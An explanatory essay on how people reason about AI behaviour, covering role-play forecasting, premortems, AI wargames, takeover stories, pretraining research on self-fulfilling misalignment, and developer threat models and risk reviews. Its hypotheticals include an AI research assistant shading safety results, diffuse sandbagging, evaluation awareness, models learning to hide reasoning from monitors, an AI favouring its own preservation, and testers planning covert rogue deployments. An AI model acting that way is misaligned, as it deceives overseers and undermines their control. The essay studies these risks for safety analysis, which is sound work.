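Knowing more about conflict doesn't seem to be a substitute for role-play. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and more experienced experts were no more accurate. Game theorists, who study how opponents should respond to each other, did about as well as unaided students in an earlier set of five conflicts. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 21 game theorists were right on 28% of decisions, against 27% for unaided students and 61% for students who played the roles.

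Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is a series of replies. Someone forecasting it alone has to predict the union's reaction to an offer, then the company's reaction to that, and so on. A forecaster who was right about each reply 80% of the time would get five in a row right about a third of the time. Role-players don't have to predict the whole series, because each one only answers what the other side has just said.

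Armstrong recommends giving players their roles before they read about the situation, because a role changes how people see the facts. He would run about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions of the situation, and use how often each outcome occurs as its forecast probability. For example, if an offer leads to a strike in four sessions out of five, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike.

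There are reasons to discount the figures a little. Armstrong himself warns that researchers who use past conflicts may pick ones that surprised experts, which would make expert opinion look worse than it is. The method also seems to lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Washington and Lee University has long held mock conventions to predict whom an American party will nominate for president. When opinion polls were also available, the conventions and the polls were each right 8 times out of 12.

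### Imagining a partner's opinions and asking about them

Most people expect perspective taking to improve insight into other people. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018, *Perspective Mistaking*) described some tests of this insight to 336 members of the public, and 68% predicted that people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better than people given no instructions.

Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments and found that taking another person's perspective did not consistently improve accuracy. The tests included reading emotions in faces, spotting fake smiles, detecting lies, and predicting what a partner or a stranger would enjoy. In the first 15 experiments, which used standard tests with strangers, participants who took the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate on average, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

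Taking another's perspective tends to make people less egocentric, but the view they replace their own with may be no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them.

The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about some or all of the questions.

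| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day as their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The drop from 4.9 to 4.0 could be chance, but the people who imagined their partner's day did significantly worse on another measure, the average distance between prediction and answer. They were also the most overconfident group. Asking helped a great deal, but only with the questions people had asked about. Their confidence was almost unrelated to how well they had done.

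Another way to learn about someone's reactions is to have the same experience yourself. In the five experiments of *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, people predicted how a stranger felt about 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the pictures. Looking at the pictures worked much better, but people underestimated how useful it was. It works because people react to the same picture more similarly than most of us suppose.

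### Opponents

Thinking of someone as an opponent may determine in advance what people imagine that person is thinking. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, asked group members to consider each other's point of view before dividing a scarce resource. This made them say that a smaller share would be fair for them, but they then took more. In one experiment, described in the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, participants in a cookie-baking contest shared a limited supply of good chocolate chips. Those who had thought about the others took more chips than those who had thought only about themselves.

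According to Eyal and colleagues, participants who took the other side's perspective in competitive negotiations overestimated how selfish that side would be, compared with people who hadn't. Because they expected greed, they tried to act first. The overestimation was weaker when the setting was cooperative.

Considering the other side's thoughts clearly helped in another negotiation. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, had 76 pairs of business students bargain over a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But they could agree on a lower price plus a job for the seller if they discovered that the seller would need work after a long sailing trip and the buyer needed managers.

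When buyers were told to think about the seller's interests and purposes, 76% of pairs reached a deal, compared with 39% when buyers were told to focus on their own role. When buyers were told to imagine the seller's *feelings*, 54% of pairs reached a deal, though with so few pairs the difference between 76% and 54% could be chance.

The results are easier to reconcile if we ask what the participants could do with their thoughts. The couples who imagined their partner's day then had to answer from imagination alone. The buyers were sitting across from the seller, so a guess about the seller's plans could become a question. Galinsky and colleagues thought this mattered, because the seller has to disclose the plans and the buyer has to draw them out and see their value. (Eyal and colleagues also raise the possibility that perspective taking makes negotiators more willing to cooperate without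 giving them any better insight.)

A safety analyst is sometimes in the buyer's position. For example, an analyst can check the account settings to find out whether the computing agent could gain by splitting its plan, but can't look up in the same way whether the agent would choose to split it.

### Imagining that the plan has already failed

The premortem is an exercise for finding what could go wrong with a project. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007, writing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. In *The premortem*, Collins checked the 1989 study Klein was citing and found that people had given about 30% more reasons, but the researchers hadn't assessed whether the reasons were good.

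Later experiments did look at quality. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming and found that the premortem did better in three of the study's tests. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project that had missed some serious risks. A panel of senior faculty judged the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested more effective changes, and were better at finding the risks that the real project had missed.

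It is less clear how much depends on pretending that the failure has already happened. The thesis *Improving Planning* compared the premortem with simply imagining the worst case. The two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions among 72 people, but the premortem produced more reasons in another experiment with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan. The thesis also covers timed field exercises with 52 army cadets, whose teams committed fewer fouls with the premortem than with the standard military method and took no longer.

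A premortem can't help anyone estimate how likely the project is to fail, because the leader has told them that it failed, but it can easily lower their confidence. In an experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its disadvantages.

### What carries over from people to AI

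The studies of conflicts and couples measure how accurately people predict, but people also use viewpoint reasoning for other purposes, such as finding weaknesses in a plan. A general who has to choose one response can't rely on a forecaster who is right 31% of the time. But an analyst looking for holes in a spending rule can list ten things the agent might do, be wrong about nine, and still find a hole. The evidence on premortems is more relevant to this use, and it is modestly encouraging.

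The low scores are a reason to distrust predictions about an AI that come from imagining being one, especially predictions about its goals. When a system has a known goal and a short list of options, the analyst can compare the options by arithmetic, as with the computing agent, without needing to resemble the machine. But when the goal is uncertain, people tend to fill it in from themselves, a habit Yudkowsky warned against in 2001.

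Assuming that other people think as we do often works. The spouses agreed about most things, and strangers react similarly to the same pictures. An AI may be less like us than any person is, so there is less reason to expect this shortcut to work. Training on human writing may make language models more like us in some respects, but nobody can tell which by introspection.

The experiments on opponents suggest that an analyst who sets up the problem as a contest between an AI and its overseers may overestimate how selfish the AI is, just as the bakers did with each other. That error is tolerable when the purpose is to find weaknesses, but it would distort a forecast. The analyst could check for it by writing the same scenario twice, once as a contest and once as a joint task, and comparing how the imagined AI behaves. If the AI is more hostile in the contest version, some of that hostility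 came from the description.

In one way, AI is much easier to study than people. A developer can place the same model in the same situation a thousand times and count what it does, while nobody could put the Argentine generals through 1975 again. The developer can also read the model's reasoning or ask it directly, as the couples did with each other, though a model with something to hide might not answer honestly.

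### Exercises in which someone plays the AI

Simulated interaction worked much better than role thinking, so it makes sense to try it with AI. The AI-box games did this with only two players.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a longer exercise with more parties. Steven Adler played the AI in one session, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The dozen players around the conference table included a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over doing what was right for humanity.

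Using dice to set the AI's motives is sensible because it stops the player from making the AI as nasty or as nice as he happens to imagine it. It also makes it obvious that the exercise takes those motives as given. Players can learn what might follow if the AI has bad motives, but not how often real training produces them.

Another participant described two sessions that started from different assumptions. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the participant thought realistic. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. Two games are too few to separate the effect of the assumptions from luck, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on choices the organisers make beforehand.

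Casting is a more basic difficulty. Armstrong advises using players somewhat similar to the people they represent, though he adds that this may not matter much because researchers have had similar results with experts and novices. But the players in those studies represented other people, not AI systems. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. If an AI loses such a game, the reason may only be that the human player ran out of ideas.

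The referee of a role-play exercise also has to imagine what would happen. In a simulated strike, the union's response comes from the people playing the union. In an AI exercise, somebody also has to decide whether a new model works or an attack succeeds, because the players' behaviour can't settle that. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* who had played both the AI Futures game and a shorter one was frustrated that the results depended on quick rulings by the person running the game. They also thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of the shorter game as from more than six hours of the AI Futures game.

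RAND, an American research organisation, avoids the casting problem in its Robot Insurgency exercise by having no AI player. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, they face a massive cyberattack that nobody can trace. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that it comes from uncontrolled AI agents whose motives are unknown.

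The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. The right response to China was incompatible with the right response to terrorists or to an AI acting alone, so they needed to know quickly who was responsible. They also wanted people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model at short notice, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis. These findings all concern what officials would lack, and the players were officials or people much like them. The exercise provides no evidence about whether AI agents would attack, because the organisers wrote the attack into the scenario.

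Players in Intelligence Rising, a role-play about the development of advanced AI, can also portray people in a race much more convincingly than they can portray a superintelligence. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators emphasised how destabilising races between AI developers were and how hard it was to reconcile the interests of companies and countries.

Green and Armstrong could score their players because the conflicts had already ended. Published accounts of the AI exercises describe lessons learned but give no comparable score, mostly because the imagined events haven't happened. Organisers could start by giving players the disguised details of a test that a developer has already run on a real model, then comparing what the person playing the AI does with what the model did. This would help show whether players are right more often than chance before anyone draws lessons from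 a six-hour game.

### Stories with an AI as the main character

Written scenarios go further, because the writers choose every move for every party. *AI 2027* (2025), by members of the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company whose AIs take over AI research. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* and a long story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared the same year. In all three, an AI has goals its makers didn't intend, and the reader follows what it does about the people in its way.

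Yudkowsky and Soares offer their story as one illustration among many and don't expect events to follow it. The summary of *AI 2027*, as Manuel quotes it on the Effective Altruism Forum, by contrast calls the scenario the writers' "best guess" and lists trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback among its sources.

A best guess of this kind can still be very unlikely. For a story with *n* details, the probability that it all happens is

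P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × … × P(*A*ₙ given everything before it)

None of the factors can be more than 1, so adding a detail can never make the story more probable. If a story has twenty details, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance. With forty such details, the chance falls to about 1.5%. Readers often feel that details make a story more probable, because they make it vivid and explain how one thing leads to another. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

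The most likely story may not be typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it twenty times. The most likely sequence is twenty heads, because heads is more likely on each toss. But its probability is only about one in 27,000, and a typical result is around twelve heads and eight tails. Similarly, a writer who always chooses the most likely next step will produce a story with fewer surprises and setbacks than real histories have.

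People who take the stories seriously can reply, as with Bostrom's takeover scenario, that other routes lead to the same disaster. The disaster can therefore be likely even if each route is improbable.

How high depends on what the routes have in common. Let *m* be the probability that developers build a capable AI that would take over if it could. Suppose there are *n* routes open to such an AI, and that each has a probability *q* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability of a takeover is then

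*m* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

With *m* at 10% and *q* at 3%, one route gives a total of 0.3%, twenty routes give 4.6% and a hundred give 9.5%. The total can't exceed 10% however many routes there are, because every route needs an AI with the motive. So the reply is a strong answer to doubts that any particular plan would work, but it doesn't address doubts that the AI would want to try. The routes also may not be independent. If the same monitoring system would stop most of them, a hundred routes may raise the total little more than ten would.

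Details in a scenario can quickly go out of date. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, one company dominates the American AI race. By the start of 2026, several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a leader with two rivals only a month behind. The change counts against *AI 2027* as an exact forecast, but anyone using it to ask what a misaligned AI could do inside a leading company now has a second case to consider, in which other companies' AIs might get in its way.

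Such scenarios can be scored in part because many of their steps have dates. Accurate predictions about computing power or coding ability would reflect well on the writers, but would provide little support for the later steps, which depend on the AI's motives. A story is probably most useful when readers ask what each step requires and look for the one that would be easiest to prevent. This resembles a premortem, and it works even if the story as a whole is far-fetched.

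### Whether such writing makes models behave worse

Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes a great deal of writing about AIs that deceive people and seize power. Some researchers worry that a model told it is an AI assistant will base its behavior on this writing. The writing would then help cause the behavior it describes, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

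Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small models (6.9 billion parameters each) that differed only in their training text about AI. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most writing about AI and about sinister non-human minds. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

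The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Another AI model had written the scenarios from articles, interviews and textbooks on AI safety. One scenario, inspired by *AI 2027*, involved an AI that is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to its own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles. The researchers wrote no documents for the scenarios drawn from textbooks, so that they could see whether any effect would spread to them.

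| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect on the situations they described and none on the others. The small effect is hard to interpret because the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50%. Lower scores are better, so the change from 45% to 51% took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance, which may mean it had become less sure of the answer.

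Removing writing about AI made more difference. This is the experiment's best evidence that existing discussion of AI does some harm. But the filter caught about 9% of the training documents, including ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result can't show which part is responsible.

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and the improvement spread to the textbook questions. It also lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in being helpful and safe. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose initial training included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Its average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last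 tenth of the initial training still gave most of the benefit.

After that further training, the model trained on the extra documents about bad behaviour made *fewer* misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They also found that some other ways of adding such documents left a model worse after further training, so the effect is not reliable.

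These figures all come from small models answering multiple-choice questions. They measure what a model expects an AI assistant to choose, and a larger model working on a real task might act differently. On this evidence, people who write threat models or takeover stories have little reason to keep them private for fear of corrupting future AIs. There is a much stronger case for developers to add accounts of AIs acting well in the same situations to training data.

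## How do developers and evaluators use it in threat models?

A developer writing a threat model has to describe each step toward harm in a form that someone can check, whereas a takeover story only has to be believable. Many threat models treat a person, such as a hacker who wants the model's help, as the possible source of harm. When the possible source is the AI system itself, the developer has to set out the harm, the goal that would lead the system to cause it, the abilities it would need, the opportunities its work gives it, the safeguards it would meet, and the evidence that would rule out that path to harm.

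Detectives group much the same questions under motive, opportunity and means. 80,000 Hours used those headings in *Landmark new METR report* to discuss a study of AI agents by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

### A research assistant that shades its findings

An AI company might have an AI research assistant run safety tests on a new model and summarise the results for managers, who read the summary and decide whether to release the model. An analyst would want to know what could happen if the assistant made the results look better than they were.

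A misleading summary does harm only when it leads managers to release a model with a dangerous fault that they would have fixed if they had known about it. Stating the harm this way shows the analyst that the summaries people use to decide on a release matter most.

More than one goal could lead the assistant to do this. It may have learned to seek good ratings because people rated its past summaries more highly when the news was good. Or it might want this particular model released because the model shares one of its preferences. An assistant that wants good ratings would probably also make the company's sales figures sound better than they are, while one that only wants the release would have no reason to. The analyst should therefore write down which goal the threat model assumes, because a check that rules out one may not rule out the other.

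The assistant would also need to recognise which findings bear on the release, and to write a misleading summary that specialists find convincing. If it can't do both, its goal hardly matters. Its opportunity depends on how the company has divided the work. An assistant that both runs the tests and writes the summary can mislead far more easily than one that tidies up a summary written by people, especially if the managers read only the summary.

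A second team might repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the tests. If a repeat always exposes a shaded result, and the assistant has shaded only one, the team has a 10% chance of catching it. If the assistant has shaded twenty, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Random checks will therefore probably expose a habit of shading but miss a single important lie, so the team should also repeat every test that could stop a release by itself.

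An analyst can rule out the route with strong evidence against any one of its requirements. The opportunity is often the easiest requirement to remove. If people rerun every decisive test, the company can make its decision without first determining the assistant's goals.

Evidence about motive is harder to get, but there is some. The company could give the assistant 200 old sets of results that experts have already interpreted. Suppose it gets 20 of them wrong, and 16 of those errors make the tested model look safer than it was. Honest mistakes should go in each direction about equally often, and a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 0.6% of the time. That would be good evidence of bias, but not of a deliberate plan, since the assistant might have learned from research papers to play down bad results. Shah and colleagues would still call this misalignment, because their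 definition includes an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned.

### Where the goal comes from

A good threat model explains how training could produce the goal it assumes an AI system has. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), DeepMind researchers compared several published accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe. They judged each account by how well it would help people choose research projects, and repeatedly criticized accounts for not adequately explaining how the dangerous system would come about.

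Their review included the first public account of Rohin Shah's own threat model, which shows how the two parts he asks for fit together. In the development model, Shah compares training to a very crude search. A computer starts with a random program, makes a small random change, and keeps the change if the program does better at its training task. With enough repetitions, frequent feedback and hard enough tasks, the search finds a capable program.

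The risk model is that a capable program will approximate consequentialist reasoning, which means predicting the outcome of each possible plan and carrying out the one that scores best on some measure. That measure may differ from the one used in training. No program could examine every plan, and a key uncertainty for Shah was what the approximation would look like and whether it would have the same dangers.

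The DeepMind researchers found that an earlier report by Carlsmith said less about how dangerous AI systems would come to exist. The report broke the argument for catastrophe into six claims and multiplied their probabilities to estimate a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith gave the first claim, that it will become possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of system, a probability of 65%, so the other five must average about 60% each. The researchers liked this approach because people can see which claim they disagree about. But they found it hard to draw concrete research questions from the report because it said so little about how the systems would be developed.

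The reviewers also suspected that multiplying the probabilities might make the total too low, since people rarely give any claim a probability close to 100%. For example, someone who should be 95% sure of each of six claims, but cautiously writes 85%, gets a total of 38% instead of 74%.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that AI companies race to build powerful models, succeed by training them on many tasks with human feedback, and take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra then followed an imaginary model, Alex, through its training. In this scenario, Alex comes to understand how people evaluate it, behaves well while they are in control, and seeks power once their control weakens.

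The reviewers thought Cotra had made a strong case for risk "under pessimistic (but not implausible) assumptions". Her argument is about what would happen if companies behaved this way, whereas Carlsmith's estimate also has to account for the chance that they won't.

### What Google DeepMind guards against

Google DeepMind's 2025 technical approach groups risks by cause, because the cause largely determines how to respond. The research assistant's case has a version in each of the approach's four risk areas.

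| Risk area | What drives the risk | An example with the research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | An employee who wants an early release tells the assistant to leave out bad results |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | The assistant plays down bad results although nobody asked it to |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | The assistant misreads a log and reports a failed test as a pass |
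| Structural risks | Incentives and culture | Several companies cut their testing short because each fears falling behind |

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They think ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and staged release, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well against an AI's mistakes. They leave structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't create alone. The risk areas can overlap, for instance when a malicious person helps a misaligned system.

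For misuse, analysts describe how someone could realistically use a model to cause severe harm, then work out which abilities the person would need from the model. They turn those abilities into tests with a threshold score. A developer can then defend the model by arguing either that it lacks the abilities, or that it has them but testers who tried hard to get past the safeguards found this difficult enough. Shah and colleagues admit that they can measure this difficulty better than they can relate it to overall risk.

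Their assumptions are much less demanding than those of Yudkowsky's Omni Test, a check of how a design would behave with unlimited power. They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. But they also assume that general abilities won't increase suddenly when developers add computing power and research effort gradually. They therefore plan for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave goal drift and new risks from superintelligence for later work.

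This makes the problem manageable, because the analyst only has to imagine being a system somewhat more capable than today's. It also makes the threat model depend on the continuity assumption. Progress can be very fast in calendar time without violating that assumption, but developers would then have little time to repeat their tests between steps.

### From testing for misuse to reporting on misalignment

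A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do about them. In 2025 such frameworks dealt mainly with people misusing models. Google DeepMind used its framework to put its misuse strategy into practice, according to Shah and colleagues. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explained that Anthropic's policy had also come into force mostly because of high-stakes human misuse.

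Anthropic wrote its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report as practice for future obligations concerning misalignment. It concluded that the models it had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

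Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made this exercise a regular duty. The version that took effect on July 8, 2026 sets rules for what risk reports must contain, what the company may redact, and how outsiders review them. Since April, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. These rules matter because a company that writes its own threat model, tests its own product and grades the result has some of the same incentives as the imaginary research assistant.

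Anthropic published the first report under the new policy in February 2026, and its risk ratings rose over the following months. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. By August it had raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

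METR reviewed a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 could often tell, its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. METR's May 2026 review concerned a different threat model from the February report, one in which AI automates research and development. METR didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from this was very low.

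### Anthropic's August 2026 argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic divides misalignment by whether the company knows about it and by whether it is pervasive, meaning present across situations, or context-dependent, meaning present only in some.

| Possible problem | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Misalignment that Anthropic has found | Expected harm is low |
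| Severe pervasive misalignment that it has missed | Very unlikely to exist |
| Severe context-dependent misalignment that it has missed | Expected harm is low |
| Misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Risk is low |

Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed. It thinks its safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from the known and context-dependent kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind.

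Anthropic considers its own use of the models a more likely source of catastrophic harm than use by customers. This makes sense if the models inside the company have wider permissions and work on more sensitive projects. One route to harm it considers, "diffuse sandbagging", resembles the research assistant's case. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. Anthropic assesses the diffuse form separately from other reversible threats. It is spread over many pieces of work, so it may never produce one dramatic action for a monitor to stop.

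Anthropic gives four arguments that it hasn't missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. It considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and also given its assessment of the current ones. Its experience with adversarially designed training and the particular training these models went through are each grounds for considering the misalignment somewhat unlikely. Anthropic concludes from all four arguments together that it is very unlikely.

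Whether four moderate arguments add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts at even odds of misalignment, and each argument divides those odds by four. One argument would bring the probability down to 20%, and four independent arguments would bring it down to about 0.4%. If the four shared weaknesses and so counted as only two independent arguments, the probability would be about 6%.

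Evaluation awareness could undermine both the assessment of current models and the reassuring record of earlier ones, since researchers relied partly on tests to conclude that the earlier models were safe. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

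Another of its claims is that its threat modelling covers every important route to harm. Testing the listed routes can't show that none are missing, and the claim is likely to become harder to defend as models become more capable than the analysts.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment. This could be useful, because Claude may notice gaps that people missed. But a misaligned Claude would be in much the same position as the research assistant, so its approval is only weak evidence that Claude is aligned.

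### What METR accepted and what it didn't

On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right.

But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk has little support if the method would probably have produced it either way.

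They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report, however carefully, would therefore tend to trust the monitoring too much.

The reason a risk is low matters, as the next table shows with invented numbers. The risk is the product of three probabilities: that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that the safeguards fail. The last column shows the risk after a more capable model raises the second probability to 40%.

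| Main reason the risk is low | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk with the more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Good alignment training | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Good safeguards | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The risk starts at one in a thousand in each row. It doubles in two of them and rises fortyfold where limited capability was the main protection. The figure for good safeguards is somewhat optimistic, since a more capable model might also be better at getting past them. Still, developers are working hard to make their models more capable. A company that is safe mainly because its models can't yet do enough harm needs to replace that protection before they become able to.

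In a June 2026 progress report, METR pointed to a benchmark on which current agents can already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. This doesn't show that agents could cause a catastrophe while people were trying to stop them, but it gives little reason to expect their capabilities to stay limited.

METR's other review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for the review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development by then. Speeding up research is a different ability from doing covert harm, but if AI is starting to speed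 up AI research, developers may have less time to improve their safeguards before much more capable models arrive.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the October review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and couldn't investigate the systems behind it, so the review is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models themselves. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was true, even though the argument for it was weak. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

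The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), complaining that the company conceded objections without changing its conclusions. He also discussed several lapses. In one, unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. In another, training had put grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, which developers read to find out what a model is doing. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor as a training signal may teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The monitor would then detect fewer problems and become less useful.

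### Worst-case assumptions and forecasts

An earlier METR study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start a "rogue deployment", running outside the company's control. For one part, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, he was told to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start such a deployment without getting caught.

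The tester's hostility was a worst-case assumption. METR didn't have to believe that Claude was evil to give him those instructions, just as the engineer of Yudkowsky's toll bridge didn't have to expect the heavy trucks. Assuming a hostile motive lets the people who run the safeguards learn whether the safeguards would hold, without first settling the difficult question of what the model wants.

A forecast requires an answer to that question, or at least a probability. An exercise with a hostile tester only provides evidence about how likely a model would be to succeed if it tried. That evidence is indirect, because a skilled person may be better or worse at the task than the model. When a researcher stood in for the AI in one test, METR cautioned that the result wasn't a forecast for current models.

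People can easily lose this distinction as they pass a result along. Suppose a tester who was trying to do harm got past a safeguard in three attempts out of ten. Someone summarising the result writes that the safeguard fails 30% of the time, and a headline writer turns this into a 30% chance that the AI will escape. Between them, they have dropped the assumption that the AI was hostile. If there is a 2% chance that the model would try, and it would do as well as the tester, the right figure is 0.6%, so the headline is fifty times too high.

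Anthropic's August report would be easy to misquote in this way, because it contains both kinds of statement. The company forecasts that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, then judges that if this forecast is wrong, its safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Quoted alone, the second judgement makes it sound as though Anthropic expects to rely on luck. Google DeepMind's description of misalignment risk, "The AI is an adversary", could be misread in the same way. Shah and colleagues use it to identify the kind of defence a developer should prepare, not to predict that their models will be enemies.

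Cotra's story about Alex becomes a forecast only when someone adds the probability that her three assumptions all hold. Her argument can change that probability, because companies that read it may take more than basic precautions, which would make one of the assumptions false. Alex might then never exist, but Cotra could still have been right about what would have happened if companies had taken only basic precautions.

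People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a forecast as a successful test. Anthropic's belief that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely is not evidence that its monitoring works. A company that forgot this might see little reason to repair a weak monitor, and would find out how weak it was only if the forecast were wrong.

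## What have tests and incidents shown?

Viewpoint reasoning makes two testable predictions. The first, about behaviour, is that a capable system will often get round an obstacle to its goal when it can. The second, about motive, comes from instrumental convergence and is that the system will want resources or survival for the sake of a goal that lasts beyond the current task. The first can be true without the second, since a system might get round a rule just to finish its current task.

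### Blackmail in an imaginary company

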